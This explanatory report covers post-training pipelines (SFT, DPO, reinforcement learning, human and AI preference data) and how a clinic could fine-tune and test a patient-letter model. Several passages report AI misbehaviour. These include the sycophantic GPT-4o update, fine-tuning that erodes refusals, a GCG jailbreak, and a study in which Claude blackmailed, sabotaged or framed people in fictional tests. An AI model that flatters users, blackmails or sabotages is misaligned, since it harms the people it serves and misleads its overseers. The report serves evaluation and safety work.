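For Instruct, the version that answers directly, the team combined rule-built pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The first judged pairs gave no better results than the previous year's data, even though the team had upgraded both the judge and the models writing the answers. The answers were so uniformly good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. The team fixed this by making sure that weak models wrote some of the answers and by always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

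| Preference data for a 7-billion-parameter test model | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| The previous year's data | 55.5 |
| New judge and better models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Rule-built pairs only | 57.6 |
| Rule-built and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. That may be true, but about 70% of the combination's advantage over rule-built pairs alone comes from one reasoning benchmark. The average advantage on the other eight benchmarks is one point.

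The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct. Programs scored the maths, code and instruction-following answers. For general chat, Qwen3-32B scored each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer.

Reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model on tasks that programs could check, but reversed some of the gains from the preference pairs. The model's score on a maths test rose from 74 after SFT to 87 after DPO and 93 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses open-ended requests, its score rose from 42 to 70, then fell to 60. The team also found that training only on checkable instructions reduced chat quality, and that mixing in prompts scored by the judge prevented this. A clinic that rewarded its model only for correct doses and dates would similarly risk making the model's tone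 worse.

Human judgement entered the pipeline when the team chose between finished candidates. Staff asked the best-scoring versions a set of questions and read the answers, a process they call "vibe tests". Preference data had been making the model long-winded, since the chosen answer was often hundreds of tokens longer than the rejected one, so the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. Maths scores fell, but in the vibe tests staff almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and the team kept it. After reinforcement learning, it also did better on benchmarks than the long-winded version.

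Reading a few dozen answers at each stage costs very little compared with ranking 200,000 pairs. It can stop a team from releasing the wrong model, though it doesn't directly train one.

### NVIDIA and the Chinese developers

The chip maker NVIDIA trains open models and publishes human preference data. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, most recently HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for training models. NVIDIA built them to train reward models, but anyone can download them. They are the cheapest way for the clinic to get human rankings, though the rankings compare other models' answers to general requests. They could help train a reward model to recognise a clear explanation, but they don't include any patient's view of a letter about a biopsy.

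Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can inspect Olmo 3's preference pairs because they were generated by machines.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of NVIDIA's recent models. Its SFT data includes about 4.4 million maths examples with answers from DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The team then applies reinforcement learning to one field or group of fields at a time. When the model gets worse at something, the team has it learn from whichever earlier version was best at it. A stage of RLHF follows, and training for software engineering comes later. The team trains in sequence because training in one field rarely damages what the model learned in another, and because each stage can have its own settings.

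The team also had an expert grade the model's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest where he had won a gold medal ten years earlier. But the model's solution to one of the six problems involved so much algebra that a person would have struggled to check every step, so the team had a language model grade it against a reference solution.

The large Chinese developers described a similar division of labour in 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used rules to score maths and code, and reward models for general requests. In its *Kimi K2* report, Moonshot had the model compare its own answers against written criteria when no program could check them. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists rules, model judges and a reward model trained on human preferences. All three companies have since released newer models, so these reports may not describe their current methods.

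### What the closed laboratories disclose

It is much harder to tell how many rankings the leading closed models use. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who the raters were, how much preference data the developer collected and how it used the data. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account).

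Only the early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had well-documented human feedback, and the developers of all three later published far less detail or none. OpenAI published InstructGPT's rating instructions and described its raters' backgrounds. For GPT-4, it reported collecting more comparisons to train reward models but didn't say how many. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its early research but has given no totals for later Claude models. Google didn't disclose the amount of comparison data for Gemini or Gemma, and Alibaba didn't describe how it hired Qwen's raters.

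Chalkidis writes that the most recent documents, including those for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not mention whether or how the companies use human data. But he also quotes Anthropic's document for Claude 3, which lists "selecting preferred model outputs" among its data workers' tasks, and he found a similar statement for Claude 4. Anthropic was therefore probably still paying for rankings in 2025, though the quantity is unknown.

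He offers several explanations for the silence besides secrecy. Developers may now care more about describing new model abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, or they may have replaced much of it with AI feedback. Only the last explanation would mean fewer human rankings, and the documents don't show which explanations apply. The grades are also one person's reading.

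His survey ends in September 2025. Lambert's 2026 textbook still describes the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models as unknown. A system card that omits human rankings doesn't show that the laboratory has stopped buying them.

### The order these pipelines share

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | Other training signals | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
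| Llama 2 | 27,540, mostly from paid writers | 1.4 million human comparisons | Reward models trained on the comparisons | The model already wrote about as well as the paid writers |
| Llama 3 | Mostly from models | New human comparisons in six rounds, some with edits | A reward model trained on the comparisons | Stronger models could produce larger datasets |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2.3 million, from models | 200,000 pairs built by a rule | Programs and a model judge, on 105,000 prompts | Imitation had stopped helping, but contrast still did |
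| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2.2 million, mostly from models | 260,000 pairs, from a rule and a model judge | Programs and a model judge, on 172,000 prompts | The two kinds of pairs helped with different tasks |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 4.4 million for maths alone, from models | A stage of RLHF | Reinforcement learning, field by field | Later stages rarely damaged earlier ones |

All of these pipelines start with demonstrations. The later stages work on answers the model writes itself, so they need a model that sometimes writes good ones. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) describes the same arrangement across recent models, with SFT preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

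They also report that SFT data has grown to hundreds of billions of tokens and that the answers often come from other models. People couldn't write that much, since someone producing 1,000 tokens an hour would need 100 million hours to write 100 billion.

The later stages use inexpensive signals in bulk. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Think model needed both of Olmo's later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning. It averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. These figures come from one run, so the gap between 72.7 and 71.9 means little, but using both stages looks better than using either alone.

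Where people fit in the pipeline varies more. Meta had people rank answers in the middle of the pipeline, while Ai2 had them read answers at the end of each stage. Both developers stopped paying people for work once a model could do it about as well. Meta did this for writing in 2023, and Ai2 had done it for ranking by 2025. The equivalent for the clinic is to have doctors and patients judge only what its programs and its model judge get wrong.

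### What people are paid to make instead

Companies selling human data have grown quickly even though models now write the demonstrations and make many of the comparisons. This is probably because their customers are buying other kinds of human data.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, divided the market for human data into instructions, preferences and evaluations. The market for instructions was already shrinking because the best models wrote better answers than most people. Demand for preferences and evaluations continued, and one of Meta's post-training leads said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF instead of instructions. By 2026, Lambert was also describing paid human work on writing prompts, which determine what a model practises, and on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

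Workers described the work in more detail in interviews with Josh Dzieza, which 凤凰网 published in translation. Some write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics. Some use a rubric to write an ideal answer, or explain each step towards it in the style of a model thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail.

The most elaborate projects simulate a workplace. A team of consultants or lawyers gets email accounts and calendars, and creates a hundred or more documents for an invented company, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres. A second team uses those files to find tasks that a model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

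Dzieza attributes this to the limits of rating. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software was an exception because a program can test code. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on experts' criteria to create a similar check for work that has no automatic test, such as financial analysis.

The same rubric can be used for training and testing. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam. Rubrics also last longer than rankings, since a requirement that a letter give the follow-up date applies whichever model wrote it. I infer that this is why buyers prefer rubrics, but they have not published it as a reason.

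Vendors have an interest in promoting the change. *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's co-founder, is partly about why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. However, that comparison is with text, not rankings.

The growth in spending is well established. At the $4 million a day that The Star reported, Mercor would pay its contractors nearly $1.5 billion in a year, more than Scale AI's revenue in 2024. The evidence that rankings make up a smaller share of that spending is much weaker. It comes mainly from job descriptions and workers' accounts, and neither Mercor nor its customers seem to have published a breakdown. Some workers still rate responses, including one of Dzieza's interviewees, who moved from writing rubrics to judging whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

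The number of rankings may not have fallen, even if their share of spending has. Suppose buyers once spent 50% of $1 billion on rankings and now spend 20% of $4 billion. Their spending on rankings would have risen from $500 million to $800 million. The safest conclusion is that experts are no longer hired mainly to produce rankings.

### Preferences from users

Once a model is in use, its users can supply preferences without anyone hiring raters. A chatbot can ask for a thumbs up or down, or show two answers and let the user continue with one. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user selects. Lambert notes that some companies train on this data and others use it only to compare models. The data can be noisy, as in his example from ChatGPT, where the two answers were very close in content.

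The clinic would get better data, because a doctor has to approve each letter before it goes out. When the doctor edits a draft, the edited letter becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one, much as in Llama 3's editing step. The draft comes from the model in use, so the data is on-policy. If 20 doctors each sign 25 letters a week and edit 30% of them, the clinic gets 150 pairs a week, or 5,000 in about 33 weeks. That is only eight weeks longer than the ranking project would take, and the doctors would have to do this work anyway.

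These pairs have their own problems. A doctor who signs a draft unchanged may have liked it or may have been in a hurry. Doctors will also correct only what they notice, so their edits will probably be better evidence of whether the doses are right than of whether a letter frightens people. The clinic needs patients' reactions to learn whether it does.

A patient receives only one letter, so there is nothing to compare it with. Methods for single ratings deal with this. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It needs only an answer and a label of good or bad. Let r be the log of the trained model's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, as in DPO, and let z be an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. With equal weight on both kinds of rating,

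loss for a good answer = 1 − σ( β(r − z) )

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ( β(z − r) ).

DPO compares a letter with another letter for the same patient, whereas KTO compares it with z, the model's average movement. The loss for a well-rated letter therefore falls below its starting value only if the letter's probability rises by more than that average. Before training, r and z are both 0, and the loss is 0.5 for liked and disliked letters alike. Suppose β is 0.1, z has reached 1, and a letter that a patient liked is now 20 times as probable as before. Then r is 3.0, β(r − z) is 0.2 and the loss is 0.45. For a disliked letter that is now a twentieth as probable as before, the loss is 0.40.

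The two kinds of rating can also have different weights, which matters if satisfied patients click far more often than dissatisfied ones. Weighting can't recover the views of patients who never respond, who may include those who found the letter hardest to read.

#### The GPT-4o update

Training a model on its users' approval can go wrong, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

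In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

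OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good results. It released the model because of those results and later called that the wrong decision.

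Ai2's team accepted lower scores for Olmo 3 because its staff preferred the model that gave shorter answers. I don't conclude from this that impressions should always override scores, but when experienced readers dislike a model that scores well, the team should find out why before releasing it.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. The person who asks a question may also be the wrong person to judge the answer, and a trial with users can hardly avoid having them do both. Lambert raises the same concern as an open question about paid raters, who often rank answers to prompts they wrote themselves.

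The danger for the clinic is that patients will like a letter because it makes a serious result sound minor. They can report that it was reassuring but can't tell whether it should have been. The clinic should therefore ask about what patients can judge, such as whether they understood what to do next, and have a doctor check that the best-rated letters are also accurate. It should use the ratings to find problems for at least the first few months before considering training on them.

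### A pipeline for the clinic at three budgets

The clinic can combine these pieces in the order that the larger developers use. The costs below use the same assumptions as before, with doctors at $150 an hour. I have added a panel of patients, who are paid $30 an hour and spend six minutes on each of 1,000 pairs.

| Step | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a current chat model on 200 old cases | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
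| Check 1,000 old letters for SFT | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Compare the trained model with the original | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Write criteria for a good letter | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Have a model judge 5,000 pairs in both orders | – | $300 | $600 for two rounds |
| Have a doctor check 200 of its verdicts | – | $5,000 | $10,000 for two rounds |
| Have patients judge tone on 1,000 pairs | – | $3,000 | $6,000 for two rounds |
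| Have a doctor judge the 850 pairs with unstable verdicts | – | – | $42,500 for two rounds |
| Total | $17,000 | $25,300 | $76,100 |
| Doctors' time | 113 hours | 147 hours | 463 hours |

With the small budget, the clinic stops after SFT, or keeps the original chat model if SFT made the letters worse. It puts the written criteria in the model's instructions and uses programs to check the doses and dates in each finished letter. The clinic's 20 doctors could finish their part in little more than a week.

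The medium budget adds DPO. A model judge compares drafts against the criteria, and the clinic drops every pair on which the verdict changes when the order of the drafts is reversed. On tone, the patients' choices replace the judge's. Before training, someone should compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected letters and remove pairs with large differences, as Ai2 did.

With the large budget, the clinic sends the unstable pairs to a doctor instead of dropping them, then repeats the process with drafts from the newly trained model. This costs about a fifth of the original $375,000 plan and takes the doctors around five weeks instead of 25. Nobody has tested this combination on patient letters, so the clinic should look at the results of the first round before paying $29,550 for the second.

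Whichever budget it chooses, the clinic should save the drafts and the doctors' edits from the first day of use. After a few months the edits will show which faults remain, and the clinic can then decide whether it has reason to move up to the next budget. I would start with the small one, because the clinic already has years of letters and can't yet be sure it needs the improvements in tone that the extra money buys.

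## Testing a model trained without human rankings

Suppose the clinic has followed one of these plans and its new model scores well in training. The score comes from the same rules, programs or judge that shaped the model, so it can't reveal errors in them. The clinic needs tests that don't depend on them. It should also run each test on the starting model, which it can go back to if the new one is worse.

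### Does the model still refuse what it should?

A chat model's earlier training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken this behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, along with later studies, as finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. A filter for toxic text can't catch such examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes one study in which training on grade-school maths weakened the safety of a chat version of Llama 2, and another in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. This may matter for the clinic, whose letters about preparing for a procedure are probably full of lists.

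Medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but rose in UltraMedical.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. Paramkusham fine-tuned three small chat models on public healthcare, legal and financial data, such as medical exam questions, and repeated each run three times. He then gave the models 200 harmful requests and counted the answers that weren't refusals. One model, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before the training. The table shows the average share of requests that the other two didn't refuse.

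| Model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

After the healthcare training, Gemma's failures rose from 3 in 200 to about 24 in 200. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also fell from 53% to 46%. The legal training hardly changed either model's refusals. These models are far smaller than the one the clinic would probably use, and the healthcare data was exam questions and research abstracts, so the clinic can't assume its own model would get worse by the same amount.

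The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of requests after legal training, but the corrected figure was 10%. His program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and it missed many because Llama often used a curly apostrophe, which the program didn't recognise. The clinic should have a person read the answers to catch such errors.

#### Remedies that researchers have tried

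Mixing safety examples into the training data, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. When Paramkusham added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices, Gemma's failure rate after healthcare training rose from 11.8% to about 56%. Results also varied widely with the random starting point. In three otherwise identical runs on financial data, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 70% of requests.

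This is probably because most of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies, not refusals. Training Gemma on those answers alone, with no healthcare data, raised its failure rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. A team that tries this remedy should use examples in which the model refuses a request, and should test the exact model it plans to release, because a second run with the same settings may behave very differently.

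Paramkusham also trained a separate safety update and added half of it to each fine-tuned model. This barely changed refusals on average but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another four points. The update came from the same HH-RLHF answers, so better data might have helped here too.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, repair the fine-tuned model without more training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model, average its internal activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a "refusal direction", r. They then edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer's output h becomes

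h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh.

The constant α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of the output that is typical of harmful prompts. For a harmless prompt, that part should be small, so β is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

Chhabra and colleagues chose the direction using a simpler version of the method that leaves out Π. They tried this version on a medical model made from Llama 2, which already refused every harmful request when someone asked plainly. But GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of odd characters to a request, succeeded 31% of the time, and the edit cut this to 4%. On another test, the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. They report that the full method improves refusals and barely changes how often the model refuses harmless requests.

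That medical model would have scored perfectly on a test that used only plain requests. Attacks are a bigger concern for the clinic if patients can write to the model or the notes contain text from outside, and a smaller one if only its own staff can use the system.

#### Would human rankings have prevented the loss?

RLHF probably doesn't prevent later fine-tuning from making a model less likely to refuse. Llama 3.2 1B had several rounds of RLHF before Paramkusham fine-tuned it, and its refusals still became less likely. The later training caused this change, though not all later training does, as the legal results and UltraMedical show.

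Preference training after fine-tuning might restore what the model lost. Chhabra and colleagues call this the predominant remedy but note that preference data for a particular field often doesn't exist. Paramkusham tried DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and saw no change. This is weak evidence against the remedy because the loss stayed at 0.69, its value before training, so the model had learned almost nothing from the pairs.

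The pairs would also have to be about harmful requests. The doctors' rankings would compare letters, none of which would be a refusal, so the clinic could spend $375,000 on them and still have a model that refuses too little. Pairs that teach refusal are much easier to make, because the refusal is always the better answer to a clearly harmful request and nobody has to rank the answers.

#### The clinic's version of the test

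The clinic could write 200 requests that its model should refuse and 200 similar ones that it should carry out. The model should refuse to tell a patient that a positive biopsy was negative, or to backdate a letter to hide a missed result. It should explain the risk of an overdose to someone taking strong painkillers. If both models answer all 400 requests and a doctor spends a minute on each answer, the reading takes about 13 hours and costs $2,000.

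The new model fails if it carries out harmful requests that the starting model refused, or refuses harmless ones that the starting model handled. Even if a model refuses all 200 harmful requests, its true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

If the new model fails the test, the cheapest fix is to go back to the starting model and put the style guide in its instructions. Alternatively, the clinic can add refusals to the training data, train again and repeat the whole test.

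### Has the model learned the judge's tastes?

AI judges tend to prefer longer explanations than people do, and a model trained on their choices may learn to write them. The clinic can check for this without a judge by having the model write letters from the same 200 sets of notes before and after training, then counting the words, bullet points, apologies and reassuring phrases in each letter. If the average letter has grown from 250 words to 400 and the notes don't call for it, something in the training rewarded length.

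Teams that used no judge should also measure answer length. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a few human labels to label many pairs, and found that its mistakes on one dataset involved pairs whose answers differed in length. They attribute this to the dataset and suggest training the probe on pairs of similar length.

Longer letters may still be better. To find out, the clinic can look separately at the pairs in which the two models' letters are about equally long. If a judge prefers the new model's letters 65% of the time overall but only 51% of the time in those pairs, most of the apparent improvement comes from length.

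Flattery needs a different test because it appears only when somebody is wrong. The clinic could ask each model 100 questions with answers in the notes, then object to every correct answer, for example by claiming that a pharmacist gave a different dose. The new model fails if it abandons correct answers more often than the starting model does. If the clinic's model writes letters and never answers replies, the false claim can go in the notes as something the patient said. A similar test exposed the sycophancy that rule-built pairs had caused in Olmo 3. OpenAI did not include such a test in its release checks for the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

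The clinic can use another AI judge for everything it can't count, from a different model family than the judge used in training. The training judge is a poor choice because the model was trained to score well with it. If that judge picks the new letters 70% of the time and the other judge only 52%, the new model has mostly learned to match the first judge's preferences. The second judge also needs to be consistent. Galatolo and Beloucif first tried judges with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which gave unstable verdicts and many ties, and settled on one with 14 billion.

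Galatolo and Beloucif found that most of the judges they tried picked the same winner on average. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges from different companies can share a bias. The clinic needs people to check whether the judges are right.

### A small comparison by people

Testing a model takes far fewer human judgements than training one, because a test only has to show which of two models people prefer, while a model in training has to learn what to prefer across thousands of cases.

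The number depends on how small a difference the clinic wants to detect. If people have no preference, the new model should win 50% of comparisons. If its true win rate is p, the number of comparisons needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good models would appear to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. For a 55% win rate, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the clinic needs about 780 comparisons.

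| True win rate | Comparisons needed | At $10 each | Patients, at $3 each | Doctors, at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $49,000 | $14,700 | $122,500 |
| 55% | 780 | $7,800 | $2,340 | $19,500 |
| 60% | 194 | $1,940 | $582 | $4,850 |
| 70% | 47 | $470 | $141 | $1,175 |

The 15,000 judgements in the clinic's original plan would have cost $150,000 at $10 each, about 19 times as much as the test. With patients as the raters, the test costs less than 1% of the $375,000 the clinic would have paid its doctors. But the clinic needs to run a new test for every version it is seriously considering releasing, so it should use this test only on the final candidates.

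With 780 comparisons, the new model has to win at least 418, or 53.6%, for the result to be significant. If it wins 400, any difference between the models is probably small, though the clinic hasn't shown that they are equally good. The clinic may decide that a small difference isn't worth the trouble of maintaining a fine-tuned model. If the new model wins 362 or fewer, people prefer the starting model, and the training has failed.

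The calculation leaves out ties. If a quarter of the comparisons are ties, the clinic needs 1,040 to get 780 with a winner. The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but judgements of the same two letters by several people aren't. If three patients judge each pair and their choices have a correlation of 0.4, the clinic needs 1.8 times the 780 judgements, or about 1,400. The clinic would do better to use 780 different sets of notes and show each pair of letters to one patient. It should also use many patients, since 780 judgements from one person would measure only that person's taste.

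Each patient should see the two letters in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The letters must be about invented patients or have the identifying details removed. A doctor still has to check that the letters patients choose are accurate.

#### What happens when the test is too small

Researchers also find human evaluation expensive. Galatolo and Beloucif compared five models, four training methods and two baselines, with 500 pairs of answers for each combination. They calculate that having people judge every pair would take about 20,000 judgements and cost $200,000 at $10 each. They used an AI judge for most of the evaluation and recruited four people on campus for a small check.

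According to the text, these people judged 250 pairs in total, but according to the caption of the results table, they judged 250 for each of six comparisons. A total of 250 is more plausible, because one win rate in the table is 76.2%, which no whole number of wins out of 250 can give, though 16 out of 21 can.

Groups that small can reveal only large differences. In that comparison, models trained with IPO on the probe's labels won 76% and lost 19% against models trained on the full set of human labels. If the counts were 16 wins and 4 losses, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence is less convincing for Galatolo and Beloucif's claim that DPO with the probe's labels clearly beat DPO with random labels. For Llama 3.2 3B, each side won 28.1% and the rest were ties.

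The clinic has an easier job because it needs to compare only two models. It can afford to do that properly.

### Letters unlike the training letters

The tests so far mostly use cases like those in the training data, so a model can do well on them and still fail on unusual cases.

In the Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on several kinds of data.

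| Training data | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with answers that also give ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of good behaviour without the reasons helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. The advice data resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on the largest set of situations similar to the test, using one twenty-eighth as much text.

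The models differed more in a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on situations like the test didn't improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

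The quality of the advice mattered too. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about those principles and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this material looked nothing like the test.

Human rankings don't solve this problem either. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary RLHF conversations and included no examples of tool use. That training had been enough for a chatbot but not for a model that could act by itself. They also tried selecting the training examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, which did worse than a language model with written instructions.

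These experiments concern ethics in Claude models, not tone in patient letters, and the team cautions that other organisations may get different results. But the difficulty seems to be common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. How well training generalises can also depend on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. The clinic should therefore repeat all its tests if it changes its starting model, even with the same training data.

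For its own test, the clinic could collect 50 cases that its training letters don't cover. One might require a letter to the family of a patient who has died. Others could have notes that contradict each other, a missing test result, or a 12-year-old patient. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each case, reading the notes and both models' letters, would finish in just over eight hours, at a cost of $1,250.

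A model fails here if it opens the letter to the bereaved family cheerfully or invents a value for the missing result. If the new model makes these mistakes and the starting model doesn't, the training has taught it to fill in a standard letter regardless of what the notes contain.

The clinic shouldn't respond by training on those 50 cases and running the same test again, because the score would rise even if the model were no better at the next unusual case. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest adding more varied letters and explaining the reasons behind them, such as why a letter about cancer shouldn't open with the appointment time, though nobody has tested this on letters. The clinic should then test the model on unusual cases that it has kept aside and that differ in kind from the ones it used to find the problem.

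### When to go back and collect rankings

Most failures in these tests need fixes other than human rankings. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests, the clinic needs to train it on examples of refusals or return to the starting model. If the model gets doses wrong, a program can catch the errors. If the letters are too long, the clinic can remove the training pairs that reward length.

The strongest reason to collect human rankings is that people disagree with the AI judges used in their place. Suppose two AI judges prefer the new letters and the patients prefer the old ones. The clinic should first ask the patients why. If they say that the explanations make the result hard to find, the clinic can add that to its written criteria and have the judges compare the letters again. If the patients can't explain their choices, or the judges still fail to predict them with the new criteria,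 the patients know something that the clinic can't write down, and the model can learn it only from their choices.

The patients must also agree with one another. The clinic can check this as with its doctors, by showing 100 of the pairs to a second patient. If the patients don't agree, the clinic might offer them a choice between a short letter and a detailed one.

A second reason is that the model serves people whose tastes differ from those its earlier training favoured. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that post-trained models make poor judges for these groups, because ordinary post-training can make the groups' preferences harder to distinguish inside a model. If many of the clinic's patients recently came from another country, the clinic should put little trust in a model's judgement of what will reassure them, and should ask the patients early.

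A team that goes back to collecting human rankings may not need as many as it first planned. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 choices by people aged 18 to 24 in Africa and used it to label about 27,000 pairs. They compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on all the group's own labels. In six of eight settings, the first model's answers more closely resembled those the group had chosen. Resemblance is a rough measure, since an answer can sound right and still be unhelpful, but the result suggests that a few hundred choices are a sensible start.

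By then the clinic would have more than that, because its 780 test comparisons are preference pairs. At least half of the letters in them come from the model it wants to improve. The clinic can train on these pairs as long as it runs the next test on new notes. With patients as the raters, another 780 comparisons would cost $2,340.
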